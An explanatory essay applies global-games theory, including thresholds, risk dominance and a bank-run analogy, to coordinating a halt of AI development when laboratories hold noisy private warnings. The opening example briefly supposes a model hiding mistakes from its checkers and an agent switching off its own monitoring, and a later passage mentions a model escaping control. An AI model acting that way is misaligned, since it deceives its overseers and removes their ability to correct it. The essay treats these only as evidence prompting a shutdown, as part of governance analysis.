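# Coordinating an AI shutdown when each actor sees only a noisy private warning: global-games models

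## What is the problem, and which ideas does it rest on?

In a coordinated AI shutdown, several laboratories or states together halt the development or use of dangerous AI systems. This is hard to bring about when no actor knows how serious the danger is, and when an actor that stopped alone would give up a great deal and achieve little. Economists study problems like this with models called global games, in which every player gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of the situation and has to guess what the others have seen and will do. They developed these models for settings such as currency attacks and bank runs. The same mathematics can also be used to study how dangerous AI must look before laboratories stop, and whether that point comes too late.

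Suppose five laboratories train AI systems of the same general design. One finds in testing that its model hides mistakes from the people who check it. Another has logs of an agent that switched off its own monitoring, and the other three have odd results that their staff cannot reproduce. Each finding is weak evidence that the whole class of systems is misaligned, meaning that the systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. Each laboratory has seen only its own evidence, but the pooled evidence might be enough to tell whether the systems are misaligned. Each laboratory's managers would stop training if they expected the other four to stop as well. If they stop alone, the danger continues elsewhere and they lose customers. So all five may continue training, although they would all rather stop together.

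### The Davos statements

Heads of laboratories have voiced preferences of this kind in public. At Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin*, their paper modelling AI competition, with this exchange. They also quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that he "would prefer" a slower pace and that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

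The quotations come from a newsletter article, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, which also attributes the "prefer" remark to Amodei. The World Economic Forum's transcript attributes it to Hassabis, though the Forum produced that transcript by speech recognition and warns of errors. In the same transcript, Amodei does ask why the industry cannot slow down to Hassabis's longer timeline, but the agreement he thinks is hard to enforce is one with "geopolitical adversaries", especially China. He says that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the remaining competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and that he is "very confident" the two of them could work that out.

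Hassabis also said that a pause by one company or one country is "no use unless the whole world agrees", in a passage that the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces from Robert Wright's newsletter. Wright commented that a conditional promise is easy to make when nobody expects the condition to come true, which seems right. The statements show that executives voice this preference, but they are weak evidence of what a laboratory would do if its rivals actually stopped.

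### Warnings and halts

A warning here is any evidence about the danger level, called θ in the models. A higher θ means more danger, and nobody observes it exactly. A warning can be a failed evaluation, where a test reveals a dangerous capability or behaviour. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, starts from this case and examines how other developers could join a pause when one makes such a discovery. A warning can also be an internal incident, such as an agent exceeding its permissions during in-house work, or a near miss, where only luck or the last safeguard prevented harm.

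Such a warning usually begins as a private signal, x, a noisy reading that only one actor sees. A published incident report is a public signal, z, because everyone sees it and knows that everyone else sees it. A signal's accuracy is measured by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. An evaluation whose results scatter around the true danger level with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a precision of 100. Doubling the standard deviation lowers the precision to 25.

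"Halt" is just as vague. It can mean that a laboratory pauses training, stops tests and in-house use, or withdraws a system that customers already rely on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term for a global stop lasting years or longer, which could cover pre-training (the main training run), post-training (the later tuning) and deployment.

What halting achieves depends on which of these an actor means. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes from developing the technology and disappears once both firms stop, and stopping is irreversible. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume instead that a firm can resume at any time, and that capabilities that have outpaced safety research stay dangerous during a pause until the research catches up. A laboratory whose evidence concerns systems already in use is closer to the second set of assumptions, because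 cancelling its next training run would not reduce the present hazard.

### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma?

Suppose that two laboratories each decide whether to pause training. A convenient set of payoffs comes from an investment example by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, which Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, reproduce in their survey of the field. In the original the risky action is to invest; here it is to halt. A laboratory that continues gets 0. One that halts gets θ if the other halts too, and θ − 1 if it halts alone. At a danger level of 0.6, laboratory A faces these payoffs:

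| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| **A continues** | 0 | 0 |

A's best reply is to do whatever B does. This is an assurance game, a kind of coordination game in which both prefer the joint halt and each will halt if sure enough that the other will. If A instead got 0.9 by continuing while B halts, because it would pick up B's customers, then with A's other payoffs unchanged, continuing would beat halting whatever B did (0.9 against 0.6 if B halts, 0 against −0.4 if B continues). If B's payoffs mirrored A's, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 0 when they could have had 0.6.

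The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma call for different remedies. In the assurance game, convincing each laboratory that the other will halt is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory convinced of this has even more reason to continue, so only a change in the payoffs will help, such as a penalty or an enforceable treaty. Laboratories are unwilling to stop alone in both games, so Transformer's observation that none of the executives at Davos will slow down unilaterally doesn't establish that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as it described them. The games differ in what a laboratory does when it knows its rivals have stopped, and Hassabis's "I think so", taken at face value, fits an assurance game.

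There is no agreement on which game AI developers are playing, and the answer probably depends on the level of danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, when risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that the game between two states depends on the risk of catastrophe and the gap in their capabilities. In one of its four "worlds", pausing is rational for both states. In another, labelled "Trust", both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing while the other races on.

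Other models give the rivalry far more weight. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the probability of catastrophe is 75.0 percent when laboratories race and 4.1 percent when one common rule sets how they divide their effort. Removing the contest for the prize, as a first step, closes more than 90 percent of that gap. If only one laboratory adopts the coordinated policy, its rivals slow down only part of the way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a "warning shot", a limited but visible disaster, would do little to stop a winner-takes-all race unless it led to new liability rules or a sharing of the winnings. If these models describe the payoffs correctly, a coordination game is the wrong starting point. The assurance game is an assumption about AI, and it is most plausible where the danger is high and the developers expect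 to suffer from it themselves.

The assurance game relies on a general property called strategic complementarity, which means that halting becomes more attractive to one actor as more of the others halt. In the example, if A puts probability *p* on B halting, its expected payoff from halting is *p* − 0.4, so it halts when *p* exceeds 0.4. With many laboratories, the payoff from halting is θ − 1 + *l*, where *l* is the share of the others that halt. This payoff is positive when more than 40 percent of the others halt at θ = 0.6, or more than 20 percent at θ = 0.8.

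With strategic substitutes, by contrast, each halt gives the remaining actors a reason to continue and free-ride on it. Very high danger can also create this incentive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how governments might verify AI restraint, examines a scenario in which cooperating through a 36-month pause carries a 2.3 percent risk and racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk. Given these risks, the leading state would rather keep waiting than restart if its rival breaks the agreement. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, at least until safety research has made a race more survivable.

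### Equilibrium and common knowledge

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each actor, such that no actor gains by changing its plan alone. At θ = 0.6, the assurance game has two equilibria in which each laboratory chooses an action without randomizing. In one both halt, and in the other both continue, because each laboratory does best to match what it expects the other to do. When θ is above 1, halting is best whatever the other laboratory does, and when θ is below 0, continuing is. These two ranges are called the dominance regions. Everywhere between them, if both laboratories know θ, both outcomes are equilibria and the theory gives no basis for predicting which will occur.

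The same indeterminacy appears in the much richer model of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, and disaster becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Of racing and lasting joint restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only restraint is when it is high. Both are equilibria when the hazard is intermediate.

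Morris and Shin trace the indeterminacy in many such models to two simplifying assumptions, that the state of the world is common knowledge and that, in equilibrium, each player is certain of what the others will do. Together, these assumptions let all players shift their beliefs from one outcome to the other at the same time.

Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing the same fact. Two laboratories may both have test results that indicate a danger level of 0.6, while neither knows that the other knows. If laboratory A sends its results to laboratory B in confidence, B learns what A has found, but A cannot tell whether B has read or believed the results, and B cannot tell how far A is relying on them. Each further message settles one doubt but raises another. An announcement made to both laboratories together removes all these doubts, because each sees the other hear it. A public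 signal therefore gives each laboratory information about both the danger and what everyone else now believes. Morris and Shin suggest that this is why financial markets appear to overreact when central bankers state the obvious.

In a global game, θ is no longer common knowledge, because each player sees only a private reading of it with a small error. This change alone can leave a single equilibrium, however small the error. In the two-player example, each player in that equilibrium takes the risky action when their own reading is above one half.

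### Where global games come from

The idea that a little doubt about an opponent can decide an outcome is older than the theory of global games. Thomas Schelling analysed it in 1960 for surprise attacks, and van Damme later linked global games to that work. John Harsanyi supplied the formal tools in 1967–68 with his account of games in which players are unsure of one another's information and beliefs. Carlsson and van Damme defined global games in 1993 and solved the two-player case.

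Morris and Shin applied the method to currency crises in 1998. In earlier models, a currency could stand or collapse depending on what speculators happened to expect of one another. Morris and Shin gave speculators slightly noisy private information about the economy and found one equilibrium instead of several. Their survey, written for a congress in 2000 and published as a book chapter in 2003, also covers bank runs and debt pricing, and separates the effects of public and private information.

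### What economists have and have not modelled for AI

Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no published paper that models an AI shutdown as a full global game, with private signals of danger, halts that reinforce one another, and a threshold derived from both. Economists have studied AI traders in global games of financial crises, but the danger in those models is a market crash. The threshold theorems therefore come from economics, and nobody appears to have fully worked out how they apply to AI laboratories.

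Closely related AI-race models each leave out part of this problem. Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms know the hazard. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is unsure whether its rival has already stopped, because news of a stop arrives late, and whether the rival is a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be such a type, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With somewhat more trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, so this kind of doubt does not single out one outcome, as private signals of danger can. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares unknown, private and public information, but that information is about how capable the rivals are.

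The closest match is *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, in which two laboratories, each with a private warning system, decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. The model produces a "hysteresis trap", in which the laboratories fear losing their place in the race and so set the level of risk at which they act so high that even compelling warnings fail to trigger joint action. Sharing evidence may not solve this, because a rival can suspect that the sender has picked evidence that exaggerates the risk. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

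The action there is a safety project rather than a halt, and competition and distrust cause the delay. In Carlsson and van Damme's example, players delay because neither can be sure what the other has seen. Neither gains anything by continuing while the other halts, and a joint halt is better for both at any danger level above zero, yet each waits for a reading above one half before halting.

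## How does private noise turn two possible outcomes into one threshold?

The cutoff of one half in Carlsson and van Damme's example is easier to understand once the costs of halting appear separately. Suppose two laboratories decide at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice, whether to pause the training of their next models. A laboratory that continues gets 0. A laboratory that halts gets θ − c, less a further d if the other continues. The cost c is what a laboratory gives up even in a joint pause, such as delayed revenue and idle computers. The cost d comes from halting alone, for example because customers and staff move to the rival. With c = 2 and d = 6, the payoffs to one laboratory are:

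| | The other halts | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | θ − 2 | θ − 8 |
| **Continue** | 0 | 0 |

If θ is common knowledge, the dominance regions lie below 2 and above 8. Between 2 and 8, everyone halting and everyone continuing are both equilibria, as in the simpler example.

### Eliminating strategies from both ends

Suppose neither laboratory knows θ. Each runs its own tests and gets a reading x, equal to θ plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Before the tests, both considered every danger level over a very wide range equally likely, and they have no public signal. A laboratory's best estimate of both θ and the other laboratory's reading is then its own reading, x. Its estimate of the other's reading has a larger standard deviation, about 1.41, because both readings contain an error.

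A laboratory with reading x expects a payoff from halting of x − 2, minus 6 times the probability that the other laboratory continues. It therefore halts when the probability that the other halts is greater than (8 − x)/6. It continues if its reading is below 2, because no probability is high enough, and halts if its reading is above 8, even if it is sure that the other will not.

Each laboratory knows that the other halts at any reading above 8. A laboratory with a reading of 7 halts if it gives the other more than a one-in-six chance of halting. It puts the probability that the other's reading is above 8 at 0.24, so it halts even if it assumes that the other continues at every reading up to 8. The same calculation shows that a laboratory halts at any reading above 6.81. At 6.5, the required probability is 0.25 and the chance that the other's reading is above 8 is only 0.14, so the laboratory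 does not yet have enough reason to halt. But once both laboratories know that the other halts above 6.81, the probability of a halt rises to 0.41, and a laboratory with a reading of 6.5 halts as well.

The argument runs upwards from the bottom in the same way. A laboratory with a reading of 3 knows that the other continues at readings below 2, and even on the most optimistic view of what the other does above 2, halting does not pay. Each round removes more strategies:

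| Round | Both continue below | Both halt above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 3.19 | 6.81 |
| 3 | 3.88 | 6.12 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 5.70 |
| 5 | 4.56 | 5.44 |
| 10 | 4.96 | 5.04 |

Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of dominated strategies. The two columns converge on 5 because, if both laboratories use the same cutoff and one gets a reading exactly at that cutoff, the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower. The laboratory at the cutoff therefore believes its rival will halt with probability one half, and it expects x − 2 − 3 from halting, which is zero when x is 5. For other costs the threshold is c + d/2. Carlsson and van Damme's threshold of one half is the case in which c is 0 and d is 1.

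The procedure assumes that neither laboratory chooses an action that is worse whatever the other does, that each knows this about the other, that each knows the other knows it, and so on. It does not assume that the laboratories expect a particular equilibrium. The accuracy of the tests affects the number of rounds but not the result. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.1 instead of 1, the second round lowers the upper limit only from 8 to 7.75, but the limits still meet at 5.

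### Risk dominance

This procedure selects the outcome that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an action is risk-dominant if it is the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to choose either action. Here, halting is risk-dominant when θ is above 5, and continuing is when θ is below 5.

The same test can use the losses from deviating. A laboratory that leaves a joint halt loses θ − 2, and one that leaves joint continuation loses 8 − θ. The risk-dominant outcome is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. At θ = 4 the products are 4 for the joint halt and 16 for joint continuation, so joint continuation is risk-dominant, although both laboratories would be better off halting. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that, in games with two players and two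 actions, iterated elimination leads to the risk-dominant outcome as the noise vanishes.

One could object that sensible laboratories would choose the outcome that is better for both, which would put the threshold at 2. Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave this principle, payoff dominance, priority over risk dominance. The usual defence, which goes back to Schelling, is that players who know they would talk each other into the better outcome can reach it without talking. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) reply that this comes close to assuming the group reasons as one person. They ask whether you would take a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. They believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first. A laboratory with a reading of 2.6 faces the same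 ratio of gain to loss, because it gains 0.6 if the other halts and loses 5.4 if it doesn't.

### The range in which both would gain and neither halts

When the noise is small, both laboratories continue at almost every danger level between 2 and 5. Each gets 0 but could have received up to 3 if both had halted. Both may be nearly certain that θ is 4, and each may correctly believe that the other is too. Neither halts, because halting at 4 makes sense only if the other is likely to halt as well, and elimination has ruled that out.

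The efficient threshold, above which a joint halt is better for both, is c. The equilibrium threshold is c + d/2, so the gap is half the cost of halting alone. If cheaper ways to use idle computers lower c by 2, both thresholds fall by 2 and the gap stays the same. Lowering d by 2 lowers the equilibrium threshold by only 1, but it also narrows the gap by 1, and the gap disappears at d = 0. A guarantee that customers' contracts survive a pause would lower d, provided that a laboratory risks losing them only when it halts alone.

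Large noise also makes it more likely that one laboratory halts alone. With a standard deviation of 1 and a true danger level of 4.5, each laboratory has a 31 percent chance of getting a reading above 5 and halting. Exactly one halts in 43 percent of cases, and the one that halts loses 3.5.

"Efficient" refers only to the laboratories' own payoffs. Morris and Shin point out that if a player benefits from the other player's action regardless of what it does itself, that benefit does not change its choice. Suppose that each laboratory gains 1 whenever its rival halts, because there is one fewer dangerous system. The equilibrium threshold stays at 5, but a joint halt is now better for both from 1 upwards, so the gap grows from 3 to 4. Including harm to people outside the laboratories would widen the gap further, because the laboratories do not count that harm. Morris and Shin treat the equilibrium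 as a benchmark for what happens when nothing else helps the players coordinate, and note that repeated play and institutions often allow players to do better.

### Many actors

For more than two actors, the standard model comes from the study of speculative attacks and political upheavals. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) starts from a static version in which a very large number of agents each decide whether to attack a status quo, which collapses if enough of them do. In the AI version, the status quo is continued development, and attacking it means halting.

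The halt takes hold if the share of actors that halt is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the danger level. Taking hold means that development stops being viable for the remaining actors too, perhaps because investors withdraw or governments step in. The required share falls from 80 percent at a danger level of 0.2 to 10 percent at 0.9. An actor that halts gets 1 − k if the halt takes hold and −k if it does not, while an actor that continues gets 0. An actor should therefore halt whenever it thinks the probability that the halt will take hold is at least k.

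If θ were common knowledge, everyone halting and nobody halting would both be equilibria at any danger level from 0 up to 1. But each actor sees only a private signal x, equal to θ plus a normal error with precision β, and there is again no public signal. Suppose every actor halts if its signal is above a cutoff x*. Two conditions determine this cutoff and θ*, the lowest danger level at which the halt takes hold. In both, Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a.

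The critical-share condition concerns the number of actors that halt. At danger level θ, the share with a signal above x* is Φ(√β(θ − x*)). This share rises with θ, while the share needed falls. The halt begins to take hold where they are equal:

Φ(√β(θ* − x*)) = 1 − θ*

The indifference condition concerns the marginal actor, whose signal is exactly x*. From its point of view, θ is normal with mean x* and precision β, so the halt takes hold with probability Φ(√β(x* − θ*)). Since this actor is on the border between halting and continuing, that probability must equal the cost:

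Φ(√β(x* − θ*)) = k

The expressions in brackets differ only in sign, and the normal distribution is symmetric, so Φ(√β(θ* − x*)) equals 1 − k. It also equals 1 − θ* by the critical-share condition, so θ* = k.

A halt starts to succeed at a danger level equal to its cost, regardless of β, the precision of the private evidence. Angeletos and colleagues measure the strength of the status quo instead of the danger, so their threshold is 1 minus the cost in the limit of very precise private signals. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) solves a related model with the same pair of equations, which it calls the critical mass condition and the payoff indifference condition.

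If k = 0.7, the halt succeeds at danger levels of 0.7 and above, and at exactly 0.7 it needs 30 percent of the actors. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the signal cutoff is 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.524, or about 0.752. At a danger level of 0.7, 30 percent of signals are above this cutoff, which is just enough. At 0.6, only about 6 percent are above it, but the halt needs 40 percent, so it fails and the actors who halted lose 0.7 each.

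If everyone had halted at a danger level of 0.6, the halt would have succeeded and each actor would have gained 0.3. The same is true at every danger level from 0 upwards, because full participation reaches the critical share at all of them. The efficient threshold is therefore 0, which is k below the equilibrium threshold. With a cost of 0.3, the actors would halt at a danger level of 0.3, even though 70 percent of them would then have to take part. In this model, the cost to each participant delays the halt more than the number of participants required does.

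### What the marginal actor expects of the others

A simpler argument underlies the two conditions, and it does not depend on the normal distribution. An actor at the cutoff needs to estimate what share of the others have higher signals, because those actors will halt. Its own signal is informative about the danger but not about whether it is more or less alarmed than its peers, so it should regard every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

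Van Damme and Carlsson prove this by counting. If five laboratories make independent errors of the same kind, each is equally likely to have the lowest error, the second lowest, and so on. A laboratory at the cutoff therefore assigns probability one fifth to each possible number of others above it, from none to all four. With two laboratories, this gives the earlier one-half chance, and with very many, the belief becomes uniform over all shares. When the errors are normal, the share halting is Φ(√β(θ − x*)). To an actor at the cutoff, the quantity inside the brackets is a standard normal variable, and Φ is its distribution function, so the share is uniformly distributed.

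The marginal actor treats the share of actors who halt as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The halt takes hold if that share is at least 1 − θ*, which has probability θ*. The marginal actor is indifferent only if this probability equals k, so θ* = k again.

Morris and Shin turn this into a rule of thumb. An actor estimates the danger from its own signal, supposes that every share of others halting is equally likely, and takes the better action. With k = 0.7 and a signal of 0.8, the actor estimates that the halt succeeds if at least 20 percent of actors join. It gives that a probability of 0.8, which exceeds k, so it halts. The supposition is wrong for actors far from the cutoff; one with a very high signal, for example, should expect nearly everyone else to halt. But the rule still leads these actors to the right action, and it comes close to the equilibrium when the noise is small.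 Managers could therefore behave roughly as the model predicts without reasoning through endless layers of beliefs about beliefs.

With more than two players, the uniform belief and Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance no longer give the same threshold. Suppose that five laboratories succeed only if all five halt. Under the uniform belief, a laboratory that halts assigns a probability of one fifth to the other four halting too, so it halts if the cost is below 0.2. By the formulas in van Damme and Carlsson's paper on stag hunts, risk dominance would have it halt at costs up to about 0.28. The thresholds differ because Harsanyi and Selten's players treat the others' choices as independent, whereas players in a global game expect those choices to move together, since all the signals reflect the same danger.

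### Why a very small error is enough

An error too small to matter for judging the danger can still remove an equilibrium, because the cutoff depends on how an actor's reading ranks among the others, and shrinking the error does not reveal that ranking. If every laboratory measures θ to within a thousandth, each still has no idea whether its reading is above or below its rivals' readings. The ranking disappears only when the error is exactly zero and all the readings coincide. θ is then common knowledge, and both equilibria return.

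Suppose the two laboratories with the threshold of 5 now have errors that never exceed 0.1. Laboratory A reads 4.5 and knows that θ lies between 4.4 and 4.6, so laboratory B's reading could be as low as 4.3. With a reading of 4.3, B would have to allow for a reading of 4.1 at A, and with a reading of 4.1, A would have to allow for 3.9 at B. After 13 such steps the readings fall below 2, where continuing is best whatever the other laboratory does. Eighteen steps in the other direction lead above 8. Although both laboratories know θ almost exactly, they therefore have no common knowledge that it lies between 2 and 8.

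The assumption that every danger level was equally likely beforehand is a convenience. Morris and Shin show that in a wide class of these games, the cutoff approaches its uniform-belief value as the private noise shrinks to zero, whatever reasonable beliefs the players start from. If the shared starting belief is precise compared with the private signals, it acts like a public signal and can bring back multiple equilibria.

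In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extend the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions when the noise vanishes. They add that which outcome survives may depend on the exact form of the noise. A laboratory that could choose among several degrees of slowing down might therefore be harder to predict than one that could only choose whether to train.

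### Why the argument needs both dominance regions

Elimination starts in the two dominance regions. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* describes these regions as having a "remote influence" on behaviour far from them. The actual danger may not be near either region, and every laboratory may know this.

Suppose a laboratory would never halt alone, however alarming its evidence, so that there was no upper region. Elimination from below would still rule out halting at readings under about 5, but nothing would rule out continuing at higher readings. If each laboratory expected the other to continue at every reading, continuing at every reading would be a best reply, and the race would never stop. There could also be an equilibrium in which both halt above 5, and the theory would again give no basis for choosing between the two.

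If only the lower region were missing, the problem would be reversed. Both laboratories would have to halt above 5, but halting at every reading, even the most reassuring, would also be an equilibrium. This is a smaller worry for AI, since some systems are clearly safe enough that no laboratory would stop work on them just because a rival had.

In the many-actor model, the dominance regions lie below 0 and above 1. Below 0, the halt would fail even if everyone joined it. Above 1, it succeeds even if almost nobody joins, for example because the danger is so plain that governments would stop development anyway. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) uses the same proof for a policymaker who faces an attack. There, one sequence of cutoffs starts from the most optimistic beliefs and another from the most pessimistic, and the dominance regions ensure that both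 reach the same limit.

Whether the upper region exists for AI laboratories is debatable. A laboratory would have to believe that some evidence would make it stop even if its competitors carried on, and that its competitors believe this about it. A laboratory might stop alone if the evidence showed that its own model was about to escape its control, since stopping would at least remove that source of danger. If the threat came equally from all the competitors' models, stopping alone might achieve nothing, however great the danger.

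### Reading the payoffs as those of AI laboratories

The theorems assume that players have payoffs of a certain form, and nobody has proved or measured whether laboratories or states do. The best support from the economics of AI comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm facing high risk wants to stop if and only if its rival does. The risk of disaster in the model depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that stops while an equal rival continues does not reduce it. A firm's profits also fall as its rival's technology improves. Both features make stopping alone unattractive, as d does here. But the firms in that model know the hazard and choose when to stop over time, so the paper supports the assumed payoffs and not the threshold.

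The many-actor model also assumes that only actors that halt receive the gain of 1. Those that continue get 0 even when the halt takes hold, while those that halted get 1 − k. The gain could be protection from penalties or lawsuits, or a place in whatever joint programme follows the halt. Preventing a catastrophe doesn't count towards it, because that benefits the holdouts too, and a benefit that everyone receives doesn't affect an actor's choice. Without a gain reserved for participants, holdouts do better, so actors would rather free-ride.

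The claim that greater danger lowers the critical share is also an assumption. It seems plausible, because if the danger were obvious, investors and governments would probably need fewer examples before turning against the remaining laboratories. But they might not see the danger that the laboratories see, and then the critical share would depend on something else.

Another difficulty is identifying the private signals. In their slides *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) raise the possibility that nobody knows what these signals correspond to in real life. AI laboratories are a better case than most, since one laboratory has evaluation results and incident logs that the others lack. But nobody has estimated the signal's precision, β, for a test of whether a model is misaligned.

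The threshold result also depends on what the actors are unsure about. Van Damme and Carlsson compare their result with a version of the stag hunt in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare worth leaving the hunt for. The state is no longer shared, and the game no longer has a single selected outcome. Suppose, similarly, that five laboratories must all halt, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a private reason to continue regardless, such as a contract it cannot break. For any one laboratory, the probability that the other four are all free to halt is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Halting is then an equilibrium at any cost up to 0.81, compared with a limit of 0.2 when the doubt is about a common danger, but nobody halting is also an equilibrium. The threshold result therefore applies to laboratories that are unsure how dangerous a shared technology is, but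 does not follow if they agree about the danger and are unsure only about one another's private circumstances.

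## How far does the comparison with a bank run hold?

Depositors deciding whether to leave a bank have much the same problem as laboratories deciding whether to halt. Halting here means pausing the training of new models or, for customers, giving up an AI service. No depositor knows exactly how sound the bank is, and what each should do depends on what the others do. But a depositor is usually safer withdrawing, while a laboratory is usually safer continuing to train, so bank runs happen too readily and halts too rarely.

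### Why a sound bank can fail

A bank lets customers withdraw their deposits at any time, but it puts the money into investments that pay well only if held for years. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this mismatch allows a bank to serve its customers but also means it can fail. People do not know in advance when they will need their money, and a bank can give those who need it early more than they would get by cashing in their own investments.

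Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example in which 100 depositors each put $1 in a bank. The bank's investment returns $1 per dollar after one period and $2 after two, and the bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after the first. Twenty-five depositors turn out to need their money then, and paying them uses $32. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, so each of the other 75 gets $1.81. A patient depositor, one who does not need the money early, does better to wait.

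If 79 depositors ask for their $1.28 early, the bank owes $101.12 and has only $100, so those who wait get nothing. A patient depositor should withdraw if they expect more than 56.25 percent of the others to do so. If all the patient depositors expect a run, the bank fails, even though its investments were certain to pay.

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a run and no run are both equilibria, and the model does not determine which will occur. They suggest that a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots could set off a run. Diamond adds that a newspaper story could do it even if many depositors knew the story was wrong, because they could still expect the others to act on it.

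### A single threshold for runs

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) turned this model into a global game in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*. Their bank's investment is less likely to fail when economic fundamentals are strong, and each depositor gets a slightly noisy private signal of those fundamentals. As in the laboratory game, the noise leaves a single equilibrium, in which patient depositors run if their signal is below a cutoff and wait if it is above.

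The cutoff rises with the payment the bank promises to early withdrawers. The table applies Goldstein and Pauzner's formula to a bank where a quarter of depositors need their money early and the investment returns either $4 per dollar or nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, depositors in the table care only about their average payment, whereas Goldstein and Pauzner's depositors dislike risk.

| Promised early payment | Patient depositors withdraw whatever the others do if the chance of success is below | Patient depositors run if the chance of success is below |
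|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 25% | 25% |
| $1.10 | 28% | 40% |
| $1.28 | 35% | 69% |

When the chance of success is between the two percentages in a table row, patient depositors run only because they expect each other to. With a promise of $1.28 and a 60 percent chance of success, each dollar invested is worth $2.40 on average if the bank keeps the investment and $1 if it cashes it in early. The depositors still force the bank to cash it in, which Goldstein and Pauzner call a panic-based run. A higher promise makes such runs more likely because withdrawing pays better, waiting pays worse, and each depositor knows that the others face the same temptation. Panics disappear only when the promise is $1.00, the same amount the investment is worth if cashed in early.

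Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that a bank should usually promise more than $1.00 to insure people who need money early, even though some panics will result. Elamin argues in *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment* that the best contract in the same setting may not be prone to runs at all. This dispute over which contract a bank should offer does not affect the threshold for a given contract.

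The single threshold required a new proof because withdrawals are strategic complements over only part of the range. With a promise of $1.28, the advantage of withdrawing over waiting grows until about 78 percent of depositors have withdrawn and the bank has nothing left. After that, each extra withdrawer lowers the others' chances of getting any money. If everyone withdraws, each has a 78 percent chance of getting $1.28, which is worth $1.00 on average. Withdrawing is still better than waiting, but by less. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that there is one threshold if, whenever waiting is the better choice, additional withdrawals make withdrawing more attractive. Their proof also assumes that the errors in the signals are spread evenly over a fixed range.

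The advantage of joining an AI halt could similarly shrink once the halt has taken effect if, for example, participants had to share a fixed compensation fund. There can still be a threshold as long as joining remains better than staying out. But the proof would not apply if the last holdout could win so many customers that continuing became the better choice again.

### From depositors to laboratories

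The parts of the two problems correspond as follows:

| Bank run | AI shutdown |
|---|---|
| Depositor | Laboratory |
| Private view of the bank's prospects | Private evaluation results and incident logs |
| Withdrawal | Halt |
| Weak fundamentals | High danger level |
| Failure of the bank | Collective halt taking hold |

The comparison is least exact in the last row. A bank fails because it runs out of money, and its balance sheet determines how many withdrawals that takes. The critical share of laboratories has no such mechanical basis. The outcomes also differ, since a bank failure caused by panic leaves depositors worse off, while the laboratories would prefer a collective halt.

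The larger difference is what happens to those who move first. The bank pays people in the order they arrive, which gives early arrivals what Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* calls a first-mover advantage. In Diamond's example, a patient depositor who withdraws while the other patient depositors wait gives up about $0.53. One who waits while everyone else runs gives up $1.00 on average. A depositor who is unsure what the others will do is therefore safer withdrawing.

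For a laboratory, halting is the larger risk. In the earlier two-laboratory game, at a danger level of 4, a laboratory loses more by halting alone than by missing a joint halt, so it is safer continuing if it is unsure about its rival. In both the bank-run game and the laboratory game, the threshold favours the safer action, so depositors abandon banks that are worth keeping, and laboratories continue at danger levels at which they would all rather stop.

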